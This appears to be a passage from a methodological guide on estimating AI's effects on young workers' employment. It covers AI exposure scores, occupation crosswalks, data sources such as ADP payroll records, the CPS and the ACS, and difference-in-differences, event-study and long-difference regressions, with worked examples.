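The automation share is therefore about 36% and the augmentation share about 57%. For the chatbot as a whole, Handa and colleagues found that 43% of conversations were automative and 57% augmentative. Automation is more common when businesses build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API). According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), automation dominates in 97% of API tasks, compared with 47% on the Claude.ai website. The index's March 2025 release covers only the consumer chatbot, so an automation score from that release leaves out API use, where firms automate most.

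Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, constructed the AI applicability score from 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They match conversations to 332 broad work activities instead of single tasks. For occupation i the score is:

a_i = Σ_j 1[f_j ≥ 0.0005] × c_j × s_j × w_ij

The first term is 1 if activity j makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. c_j is the share of conversations involving the activity in which Copilot completed the task, s_j is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w_ij is the activity's importance in the occupation. If an activity makes up 30% of a job, Copilot completes it 80% of the time, and half of the conversations have at least moderate scope, it adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the score. If it accounts for only 0.04% of use, it adds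 nothing. Because the cut-off strongly affects the level of the scores, Tomlinson and colleagues advise using them only to compare occupations.

They calculate the score twice, once for what the user wants to achieve and once for what Copilot does, and average the two. In 40% of conversations, the two sides have no activity in common. For example, when someone asks how to fix a boiler, the user's activity is repairing and Copilot's is explaining. Researchers studying displacement have reason to use only the second score, because it covers work the AI performs itself.

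The last of the main measures combines capability with use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a report for Anthropic on labour market impacts, call it observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula for a task:

r_i = 1[work use_i ≥ 100] × 1[β_i ≥ 0.5] × m_i

A task's score, r_i, is zero unless the task has at least 100 work-related observations in Claude's traffic and GPT-4 rated it E1 or E2. If it meets both conditions, r_i equals m_i, which ranges from 0.5 for purely augmentative use to 1 for full automation. An occupation's score is the average r_i of its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes. Authorising drug refills has the maximum β of 1, but its r_i is zero because Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and about 30% of American workers are in occupations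 that score zero.

This composite uses β as one of its two gates, so it cannot independently confirm β. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly argues that a hybrid score based partly on theoretical exposure is not independent evidence of adoption.

### From task scores to the codes in the data

Task weights can change a score a lot. In the receptionist example, β is 0.40 if core tasks count double and 0.33 if all tasks count equally. If greeting visitors takes half the day and each of the other five tasks takes a tenth, weighting by time gives 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. Eloundou and colleagues weight core tasks double in most of their results and all tasks equally in others. Mouchel and colleagues derive time shares from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. Time weights are best for studying labour demand, because employers pay for hours, but they depend on rough estimates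 of how long tasks take.

Researchers then match the ratings to employment data using a crosswalk, a table that translates one set of occupation codes into another. The GPT-4 ratings use eight-digit codes from the 2018 edition of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and ADP's payroll data use the 2010 edition, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduce the ratings to six-digit codes and then translate those to 2010 codes. When several codes map to one, researchers have to average the scores. Suppose a 2010 code covers two 2018 codes with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and 90% of the workers are in the first. A simple average gives 0.5 and an employment-weighted one gives 0.26, which may put the occupation in a different quintile.

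Crosswalks also leave some workers unmatched. Yin and Ogut merged several usage-based scores into the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, and could match only 65.9% of their full sample. Of the matched workers, 31% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 47% of the unmatched workers. The unmatched workers are concentrated in the skilled occupations that matter most in a study of AI. Researchers should therefore report the share of employment that matched, by exposure and education, before reporting any estimate.

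Using American exposure scores in other countries also assumes that a task is equally exposed everywhere. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate the same tasks for exposure to automation in 124 economies, taking local conditions into account. The typical rank correlation with the American ordering of occupations was 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. American scores may therefore be adequate for high-income countries such as Denmark, but they are a poor guide to exposure in low-income countries such as Malawi.

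### Groups or a continuous score

A continuous score uses all the information in the ratings but brings back the odd weights of a single slope. Quintiles avoid those weights, but their cut-offs can be arbitrary, especially when many occupations have low or identical scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* notes that firefighters have an α of only 0.11, which is just above the median, so a split at the median would count them as more exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to merge the bottom two quintiles of automation share because more than a fifth of the occupations with enough usage data had a share of zero.

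Comparing only the most and least exposed workers gives the largest contrast in exposure, but these groups are also the least similar. Massenkoff and McCrory compare workers in the top quartile of observed exposure with workers who score zero. Before ChatGPT's release, the top group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the zero group. Quintiles are the better default for a main result, provided the researcher sets the cut-offs before looking at the employment data and also reports results for the middle groups.

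### The date of the score

Ideally, the score would predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The original AIOE, suitability for machine learning and Webb's measure do, but they describe older technology. The GPT-4 ratings date from early 2023, when employers had hardly responded to ChatGPT. The Copilot data come from 2024 and the first wave of Anthropic's index from December 2024, so these usage records can reflect employers' responses. Their rankings also change from one release to the next.

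Re-rating the tasks with newer models keeps exposure scores up to date with the technology, but the scores may then reflect the employment changes they are supposed to explain. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven open-weight models a 2026 version of the rubric, along with news articles up to June 2026 and research abstracts on AI and employment. If those articles report that firms are replacing call-centre staff, the models may rate call-centre work as more exposed for that reason. Mouchel and colleagues also ran a version without these documents, which is safer for a difference-in-differences study, although a recent model may have been trained on the same news.

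### Exposure of firms, industries and regions

Some outcomes exist only for a whole firm, industry or region. A researcher then averages the occupational scores, weighting each by its share of employment before the event:

X_r = Σ_o s_ro E_o

The exposure of region (or firm) r is the sum of s_ro × E_o over all occupations, where E_o is the score of occupation o and s_ro is that occupation's share of employment in r at a fixed date before November 2022. Economists call this a shift-share measure. For example, an accountancy firm with 60 accountants (score 0.6), 25 receptionists (0.4) and 15 cleaners (0) has an exposure of 0.36 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.46. If the firm later cut 20 accountants, updating the shares would lower its exposure to 0.425. The shares have to stay fixed because otherwise a firm could be recorded as less exposed as a result of cutting exposed staff.

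The same average can be calculated for industries. In the version by Felten and colleagues, legal services is the industry most exposed to language modelling, followed by securities and other investments. Some workers may have no occupation code, as with the roughly 30% of ADP's sample whose job titles are missing. The shares of the scored occupations then do not add up to one, and the researcher should either rescale them or control for the share of workers who have a score.

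To see when the measure is valid, take the long difference Δy_r = a + bX_r + e_r, where Δy_r is employment growth and e_r stands for everything else that affected region r. The estimate of b is biased if X_r is correlated with e_r. Since X_r is a weighted sum,

Cov(X_r, e_r) = Σ_o E_o c_o, where c_o = Cov(s_ro, e_r)

c_o is positive if occupation o is concentrated in regions that grew for other reasons, and negative if it is concentrated in regions that shrank. The sum is zero in either of two cases:

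- Every c_o is zero. Regions with different mixes of occupations would then have grown alike without AI, which is parallel trends again, applied to places.
- Some c_o are not zero, but they are unrelated to the exposure scores across occupations. The shares add up to one, so the c_o add up to zero, and what remains depends only on whether high scores go with high or low c_o. This case also needs many occupations, none of them dominant, for chance differences to cancel out.

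AI exposure does not fit the second case well, because the scores closely follow the divide between office and manual work. Suppose higher interest rates slowed hiring in cities with many software firms. Software developers have high scores and would have a negative c_o, so the estimated effect of AI would include part of the slowdown. Comparing regions that have the same total share of office jobs and differ only in the mix of office work makes the assumption easier to defend, but it discards much of the variation in exposure.

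### How closely the measures agree

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIOE, original and language variant | 0.98 |
| GPT-4's β and the usage-calibrated 2026 index of Mouchel and colleagues | 0.91 (ranks) |
| GPT-4's β and Copilot applicability | 0.73 (weighted by employment) |
| GPT-4's β and observed exposure | 0.70 (ranks) |
| Usage-based scores and workers' own reports of using AI | at most 0.41 (ranks) |

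The fourth figure overstates the agreement, because observed exposure has β built into it. Mouchel and colleagues also checked whether β predicts which tasks people use Claude for. Among tasks that GPT-4 rated E1 or E2, a task with recorded use had a higher β than a task without it about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Most of the agreement between capability and use therefore comes from both measures ranking manual work lowest. They disagree far more about the order of office jobs, where a study of displacement needs the ranking to be right.

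The amount of credit for E2 affects the agreement as well. If only direct exposure counts, the rank correlation between β and the index of Mouchel and colleagues falls from 0.92 to 0.54. (The 0.92 comes from a slightly different calculation than the 0.91 in the table.) Even with half credit, some occupations move a long way:

| Occupation | GPT-4's β (2023) | Usage-calibrated index (2026) |
|---|---|---|
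| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Under the 2026 rubric, the model labels a task by its most time-consuming part. This lowers the scores of jobs that require physical presence, such as court reporting, and raises those of document-based jobs. Copilot data also suggest higher scores for proofreaders and software developers, whose exposure Tomlinson and colleagues think β understates.

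The measures also differ in how strongly they correlate with pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that the correlation between an occupation's score and its median wage is 0.54 for AIOE, 0.42 for β, 0.27 for Webb's measure and −0.07 for suitability for machine learning. Any shock other than AI that affected well-paid office workers after 2022 will therefore bias an estimate that uses AIOE more than one that uses Webb's scores.

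### Choosing a measure for displacement

An early score based on AI's capabilities avoids reverse causation and does not depend on who uses a particular chatbot, but it does not measure displacement. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as potential impact, regardless of whether AI would replace labour or make it more productive. A tool that halves the time a translator needs for a page could halve the number of translators, or lower the price enough that customers order twice as many pages.

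An average over tasks also hides how the exposed tasks are distributed. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which employment effects may appear only once AI has reached every task in a job, so an occupation in which AI can do 90% of the work may lose no jobs until it can do the remaining 10%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the scores also take today's division of work as given, although firms may reorganise the work so thoroughly that some of the tasks disappear.

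Usage-based measures track displacement more closely because they can separate automation, in which people hand a task to AI, from working on the task with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that only automation was associated with weaker employment growth among young workers. But chatbot records cover only people who still do the work, so if a firm replaces its copywriters, their conversations drop out of the data. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data capture how AI helps its users better than they capture whom it replaces. Records of automated API traffic fill part of this gap, but they cover only one vendor's customers. Handa and colleagues add that users may rework Claude's answers outside the chat window, so some conversations that look like automation may not be.

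The GPT-4 or human version of β is the better main measure for a causal estimate of displacement. Reporting results for α as well shows how much the estimate depends on the weight β gives to E2 tasks. The automation share can then test the mechanism. If AI is replacing workers, then among occupations with the same β, those where people hand tasks over to the chatbot should lose more jobs than those where people work through tasks with it.

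## Choosing the employment data and the outcome

Once every occupation has an exposure score, researchers need to count the people working in each one. The ideal source for studying young workers would cover every job in the country each month and record each worker's age and occupation. No American source does all of this, so researchers have to choose which of these features to give up.

| Source | Frequency and delay | Age and occupation | Main weakness |
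|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | Monthly, about two months late | Both | Covers only ADP's clients |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Monthly, a few weeks late | Both | Very few people in each group |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | Yearly, with a long delay | Both | Too slow to follow recent changes |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Quarterly, about a year late | Age and industry | No occupations |
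| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly or monthly | Occupation of the last job | Many unemployed people never claim |
| Online career profiles | Almost continuous | Job titles, with age usually estimated | Covers only people who keep a profile |
| Job postings | Almost continuous | Occupation only | A posting may not lead to a hire |
| Nordic registers | Monthly or yearly | Both | Small countries with different labour markets |

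The Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the official American unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month. Each month since 2021, it has included only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A count of 36 has a sampling standard error of about 6, or 17%, which is roughly the size of the effect researchers are looking for.

Researchers can reduce the noise by using broader groups and longer averages. *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, divides occupations into thirds and uses 12-month averages of the CPS. The most exposed third's share of employment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. If everyone behind that decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate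 would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. However, 12-month averages spread a sudden change over a year, so researchers cannot use them to tell when the change began.

The CPS is better suited to studying workers of all ages. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Yale's Budget Lab used the CPS and found little relationship between exposure and total employment. That is compatible with the payroll results, because employment across all ages in quintile 5 also grew in the ADP sample.

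The QWI come from wage records that employers file quarterly with state agencies for tax purposes. The agencies send the records to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers by Social Security number (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). The indicators cover most American jobs but are published late. The Census Bureau's release for the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, reported hires for the third quarter of 2023.

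Data on unemployment insurance claims arrive quickly and help detect layoffs. But Equitable Growth cites an official estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. People looking for a first job usually cannot claim them, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

Online profiles and job postings offer detailed job titles, but AI may distort both sources. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Postings also don't show the age of the workers hired. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR, reports that postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. That growth may be mostly in jobs for experienced developers.

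The choice of data source can reverse a conclusion. Using online profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll records, and the link remained. They attribute the difference to the samples, but they also defined junior hires by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job.

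Registers in Denmark and its neighbours come closest to the ideal because they cover nearly everyone over time. Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbot use in Denmark and found changes in people's tasks but not in their employment, hours or earnings. This is strong evidence about Denmark, but it may not apply to the United States, where firms hire and dismiss workers under different rules.

### The ADP sample

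ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million Americans. From ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues select full-time employees under 70 with positive earnings, at firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This gives them a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They also use a smaller panel of firms with records back to January 2018, which covers a longer period before ChatGPT.

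A balanced panel, which holds the set of firms fixed, is necessary because firms join and leave ADP. If a client with 5,000 employees switches to another payroll company, its employees disappear from the records even though nobody lost a job. In the sample that includes firms that join or leave, employment fell by 3.7% from November 2022 to June 2026, while total American payrolls grew. But a balanced panel excludes every firm founded after January 2021 and every firm that closed. If young people now start their careers at new companies more often, the panel misses those jobs.

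The sample also has too many large firms and almost none with fewer than ten employees. It overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale and underrepresents retail, hotels and restaurants. Highly exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than they do in national surveys.

An in-house team at ADP assigns more than 7,000 standard job titles to occupation codes. Roughly 30% of workers have no title on record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give each of them the worker's most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the next later one, and drop anyone who still has no code.

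The filling rule affects the size of the decline. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5, employment in June 2026 was 92% of its November 2022 level with no filling, 93% with earlier codes only, and 88% with both earlier and later codes, the paper's main method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the filling rule does not drive their findings. Employment does fall under all three methods, but the 12% fall under the main method is 1.5 times the 8% fall with no filling.

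Part of the difference may arise because June 2026 is the last month in the data, so no later code exists to fill its gaps. Filling with later codes can add workers to November 2022 but not to June 2026, which makes every group appear to grow less. This distortion cancels out of the kept-pace gap if it is proportionally the same in every quintile, but it may not be, because the share of missing titles differs across industries. A researcher using payroll records should report the gap as well as the headcounts under each filling rule.

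Outside researchers cannot check these choices directly because the records are confidential. Stanford publishes only results by occupation.

### Checking ADP against the ACS

The ACS is a useful check because it is large and covers workers at every kind of employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two sources, averaging ADP's monthly figures to match the annual survey. Growth in quintile 5 minus growth in quintile 1 was −0.132 (about −13 percentage points) in the ADP sample and −0.022 in the ACS, where the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.055 to +0.011. That interval includes zero and is far from −0.132, so sampling error in the ACS cannot explain the disagreement.

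The ADP sample's exclusion of part-time and self-employed workers cannot explain the difference between the ADP and ACS results either. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees changed its gap only to −0.019. The table breaks down the restricted comparison by sector.

| Sector | Share of young workers (ADP) | Share of young workers (ACS) | Gap in ADP | Gap in ACS | Gap in ACS, unweighted |
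|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.244 |
| Goods-producing | 23% | 20% | −0.037 | +0.057 | +0.056 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −0.109 | −0.049 | −0.097 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −0.074 | +0.245 | +0.112 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −0.080 | −0.015 | −0.042 |
| All sectors | 100% | 100% | −0.132 | −0.019 | −0.042 |

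In professional, information and financial services, the ADP and ACS data agree closely, although the ACS interval is wide (−0.353 to −0.072). They disagree most in education, health and public administration, mainly about the least exposed jobs, which serve as the comparison group. Employment of young workers in quintile 1 of that sector, which includes home health aides, grew by 15% in the ADP sample and fell by 12% in the ACS.

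Part of the fall in the ACS comes from a change in its weights. Each respondent's weight is the number of people they represent, and the employment total is the sum of employed respondents' weights. For 2024 the Census Bureau adopted a better method of estimating international migration and revised the population totals behind the weights. The revision most affected people who are not householders, such as adults living with their parents. Among young workers, 73% in quintile 1 are not householders, compared with 62% in quintile 5.

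The number of young respondents in quintile 1 grew by 4.2% from 2022 to 2024, but their weighted total grew by only 0.1%, so their average weight fell by about 4%. In quintile 5, the average weight fell by less than 2%. The new weights therefore reduced measured growth more in the least exposed jobs, which made the gap look smaller. The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and rates across these years instead of totals "whenever possible", but a difference-in-differences on headcount compares totals.

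Counting every respondent equally widens the ACS gap from −0.019 to −0.042, which closes about a fifth of the distance to ADP's −0.132. This gives an idea of how much the revision matters, but it is not a better estimate, because the weights also correct for who answers the survey. The mix of industries explains little more. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS's sector shares moves the ADP result only from about −0.13 to −0.11.

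Most of the discrepancy therefore remains unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers may have moved to firms outside the ADP sample. If a five-person company hires a bookkeeper who would once have joined a large firm, the ADP sample shows a job loss that the ACS does not. Until someone can test this, ADP's 19% shortfall should not be applied to the whole American economy. The evidence for a sizeable gap in white-collar industries is much stronger. The ACS comparison also stops in 2024, and ADP's gap between quintiles 5 and 1 has since widened to about −0.205.

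### Fewer hires or more departures

A headcount shows how many people work in an occupation but not why the number changed. For a fixed age group,

change in headcount = hires − separations − net ageing out + net switching from other occupations

Separations are departures from a firm for any reason, and net ageing out is the number of workers who turn 26 minus the number already employed who turn 22. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, employers hire 50 workers, 35 leave and net ageing out is 15, so the number stays at 100. If hires fall to 38 and separations to 30, the number falls to 93, even though fewer people left their jobs.

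In payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm in one month but not in the month before, and a separation when the reverse happens. They divide the twelve-month total of each by headcount at the start of the period. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age. Among young workers, a gap in hiring rates opened between the jobs most and least exposed to AI, and neither separations nor workers ageing out of the group explains the divergence in employment.

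Other researchers have reached the same result with the CPS, which records people's monthly moves between work, unemployment and inactivity. Ahn and Carollo (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that job-finding rates fell more for workers in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, while job-loss rates hardly differed. Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in young exposed workers moving from employment to unemployment, but the chance of finding an exposed job on entering the labour force fell by more than three percentage points between November 2023 and late 2025. The main hint of extra layoffs comes from unemployment claims by exposed graduates in California.

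Hiring and departures depend on each other, so a fall in hiring does not prove that demand is weaker. In the example, separations fell by five, so a firm that only replaces leavers would have hired five fewer people without any change in technology. The fall in separations does not explain the other seven missing hires.

### Young hires in the wage records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses the QWI to study workers aged 22 to 24. Because the QWI do not record occupations, Tucker compares groups of jobs defined by industry and state, ranked by AI exposure. Hiring of young workers in the most exposed groups fell substantially immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. Over the following ten quarters, regression-adjusted employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 12%, mainly because of lower hiring, while employment in less exposed industries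 remained stable.

The hiring rate largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a fraction of a smaller workforce. Suppose 1,000 young workers hold one kind of job and employers hire 100 people for it each quarter, a rate of 10%. If hires fall to 88 and employment then shrinks to 880, the rate returns to 10%, even though employers are hiring 12 fewer people each quarter. A researcher who looked only at the rate would conclude that hiring had recovered.

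Tucker also separates hires that replace leavers from hires that add to a firm's young workforce. Both dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, relative to hires of older workers in the same industries. The drop in replacement hires suggests that firms stopped filling some of the jobs that young people left, which a fall in quits alone would not explain.

The timing is less clear in other results. A triple difference takes the gap between more and less exposed industries among young workers and subtracts the same gap among older workers. It gives some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons for the earlier shift. Monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment through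 mid-2025, but Tucker finds no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hires.

These results matter because wage records do not depend on which firms choose ADP. The 12% decline by mid-2025 is close to the 15% shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured in July 2025, although the two numbers are not directly comparable. The weakness of Tucker's design is that industry is a crude stand-in for occupation, so a hospital's accountants count as hospital workers. A few sectors also make up most of the top exposure quintile, so a downturn in one of them could look like an effect of AI. However, Tucker finds that exposure is associated with lower employment among young workers within most sectors, which makes that explanation less likely.

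### People who never got a first job

Unemployment is a poor outcome variable for studying displacement when the damage comes through hiring, because the CPS records an unemployed person's occupation as their most recent job, not the job they want. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who cannot find work as a programmer, who is counted under a previous job, if there was one, and never as an unemployed programmer.

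The error can even reverse the sign of the result. Suppose 3 of 100 programmers (3%) and 10 of 200 waiters (5%) are unemployed. Firms then stop hiring junior programmers, and ten graduates who waited tables as students cannot find work. They are counted as unemployed waiters, so the waiters' unemployment rate rises to 20 out of 210, or 9.5%, while the programmers' rate stays at 3%. A difference-in-differences estimate would imply that AI had reduced programmers' unemployment relative to waiters'.

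This limits what the usual unemployment comparison can show. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.85 in the least exposed. That is reasonable evidence against mass layoffs of exposed workers, but little evidence about graduates who were never hired into exposed jobs. The result also depends on how workers are grouped. Ahn and Carollo use the same survey but combine exposure with adoption, and they found a larger rise in unemployment among workers who were high on both.

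*AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, recommends the employment rate instead, which is the share of an age group that has a job. Unemployment falls when people give up looking, and the participation rate does not change when someone loses a job and starts looking for another. The employment rate avoids both problems. By that measure, outcomes worsened for people aged 22 to 25 with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. EIG concludes that the puzzle concerns young people in general, not graduates in particular. But an AI shock to graduate jobs could produce the same pattern, because graduates who take jobs that do not need a degree could displace people without one.

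The employment rate cannot be split by occupational exposure, because people without jobs have no current occupation. People can instead be classified by something they settled before looking for work, such as their college major. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each major by the exposure of the occupations its recent graduates typically entered, then follows graduates in administrative records. A computer science graduate counts as exposed whether they become a programmer, become a waiter or have no job.

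In the version that the Census Bureau published in September 2026, graduates in the most exposed tenth of majors became five percentage points less likely to be employed soon after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors that hire these graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-wage sectors such as restaurants and retail. These moves are direct evidence of the spillover that a comparison of occupations counts twice. The effects shrink as graduates gain experience. They began right after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had adopted it, so other causes may have contributed.

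### Why pay can look unchanged

Average pay depends on who remains in the group. Suppose a firm has four juniors on $50,000 and four seniors on $100,000, an average of $75,000. If two juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to $83,333 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore look separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure. The differences in pay were small compared with the divergence in employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

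Even perfect data on pay in exposed jobs would miss most of the earnings loss, because they cover only people who got those jobs. Orr and colleagues find a 13% fall in initial earnings because they also count graduates who ended up elsewhere.

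## Writing the regression and its standard errors

A researcher with an exposure score for every occupation and a headcount for every age group still has to choose which workers the regression compares. Depending on that choice, the estimated shortfall of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, ranges from about 5% to about 19% in the same ADP payroll records.

### One coefficient for the whole period

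The simplest form has occupation and month fixed effects and one term that switches on when ChatGPT appears. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, write it as

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + βW_it + ε_it

Y_it is the unemployment rate or average weekly earnings of occupation i in month t, from the CPS. The fixed effects α_i and δ_t remove permanent differences between occupations and shocks common to all occupations, and ε_it is the error term. W_it is 1 after ChatGPT's release for occupations with above-median exposure, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the above-median indicator with the exposure score gives the exposure-times-post regression that Hartley and colleagues use.

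Every occupation with data on both sides of the release helps identify β, meaning that changes in its data can move the estimate. If no months are missing, β is the exposed group's average lead over the comparison group in all later months, minus its average lead in all earlier ones. The result therefore depends on when the data start. Chen and colleagues' records begin in January 2010, so their "before" average covers almost 13 years, including the pandemic.

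They estimated that exposure raised weekly earnings by about $95 and unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, but doubted that either effect was causal because the exposed and comparison occupations were already on different trends. Using synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the comparison occupations to match the exposed ones' earlier trend, they estimated an earnings gain of $89 and almost no change in unemployment.

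### One coefficient for each month

An event study replaces the single β with a series:

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + Σ_k β_k × 1[t − T₀ = k] × 1[i is exposed] + ε_it

T₀ is the release date and k counts months from it. The sum leaves out k = −1, the last month before the release, so β_k is the exposed group's lead over the comparison group in month k minus its lead in the reference month. The same occupations still identify the estimates, but the baseline is now one month instead of the whole pre-release period.

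The event study and the single coefficient can differ by a lot. Suppose a pandemic boom put exposed occupations 4 points ahead of the comparison group on average before the release, but the lead had disappeared by November 2022, and they trailed by 8 points in every month afterwards. The event study gives −8 and the single coefficient gives −12. The extra 4 points come from the end of the boom.

If the reference period is a single month, that month's sampling error also affects every coefficient. This hardly matters in the ADP sample, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues have 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. In a small survey, an unusual reference month can shift all the estimates, so using the average of a quarter or a year as the reference is safer.

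### The long difference

A long difference uses only the two end dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' version has one row per occupation:

ΔE_o = a + b₂Q2_o + b₃Q3_o + b₄Q4_o + b₅Q5_o + e_o

ΔE_o is the percentage change in occupation o's employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Q5_o is 1 if the occupation is in quintile 5 and 0 otherwise, and the other indicators work the same way. Quintile 1 has no indicator, so a is its average growth and b₅ is quintile 5's average growth minus quintile 1's. Using the change in employment removes the effect of an occupation's permanent characteristics on its employment level, and including a removes changes common to all occupations.

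The regression weights each occupation by its employment. Suppose a quintile contains 1,000 young accountants, whose number falls by 10%, and 10 young travel agents, whose number rises by 50%. The simple average of the two changes is a 20% rise, although the quintile has 95 fewer workers. Weighting by starting employment gives −9.4%, which is the change in the quintile's total headcount. Weighted estimates therefore describe the average worker rather than the average occupation, and a few large occupations can determine the result. The pattern in the ADP data is broader. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers rose in about 60% of quintile 1 occupations but only about 30% of those in quintile 5.

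For workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records back to 2018, the estimates without controls are:

| Compared with quintile 1 | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintile 2 | +0.039 | 0.040 | −0.039 to +0.117 |
| Quintile 3 | −0.013 | 0.042 | −0.095 to +0.069 |
| Quintile 4 | −0.145 | 0.041 | −0.225 to −0.065 |
| Quintile 5 | −0.179 | 0.036 | −0.250 to −0.108 |

The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so for quintile 5 the data are compatible with a gap of 11 to 25 points. In the larger set of firms with records back to 2021, the estimates are −0.164 for quintile 4 and −0.193 for quintile 5. Controlling for an occupation's share of college graduates cuts the quintile 5 estimate by about half.

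The table is enough to check which differences between adjacent quintiles are statistically significant. All four estimates share the noise in quintile 1, which cancels when we subtract one from another. The standard error of the difference between quintiles 3 and 4 is therefore at most √(0.042² + 0.041²) = 0.059. The estimate drops by 0.132 between them, more than twice that standard error. The drop from quintile 4 to quintile 5 is 0.034, too small to distinguish from zero.

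The data show one step, between quintiles 3 and 4. AI could produce this step if it reduces employment only once it can do enough of a job. But the step also roughly separates nurses, lorry drivers and schoolteachers from managers, lawyers and designers, so any shock to desk work would produce it too. A steady decline across all five quintiles would have been better evidence of an effect of AI. Quintiles are also only a ranking, so the average score may rise more between some neighbouring quintiles than between others.

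The two dates also fall at different times of year, one in November and the other in June. Quintile 1 includes groundskeepers and construction labourers, and firms employ more of both in summer. If full-time staff follow that pattern, the comparison overstates quintile 1's growth and makes the gap look too wide. Comparing the same month in each year avoids this. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) compares each of the first two quarters of 2026 with the same quarter of 2023.

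Their November 2026 revision also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the form of the regression. They score each occupation's exposure to successive generations of AI and relate the increase in exposure to CPS employment. In the long difference to 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. With occupation and time fixed effects and every quarter from 2023 to 2026, the decline was about 5%. The fixed-effects version averages over early quarters, when the gap was smaller.

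### Older workers as a placebo and as a third difference

A placebo test applies the same method to a group that should show no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues run the long difference separately for each age group:

| Age | Quintile 4 | Quintile 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.145 (0.041) | −0.179 (0.036) |
| 26–30 | −0.064 (0.032) | −0.048 (0.033) |
| 31–34 | −0.045 (0.028) | −0.014 (0.030) |
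| 35–40 | +0.003 (0.026) | +0.001 (0.031) |
| 41–49 | +0.065 (0.030) | +0.031 (0.032) |
| 50 and over | +0.015 (0.027) | −0.009 (0.029) |

The standard errors are in brackets. For workers aged 35 to 40 in quintile 5, the interval runs from about −6 to +6 points. This interval excludes a decline as large as the one among young workers, but not a loss of 5 points.

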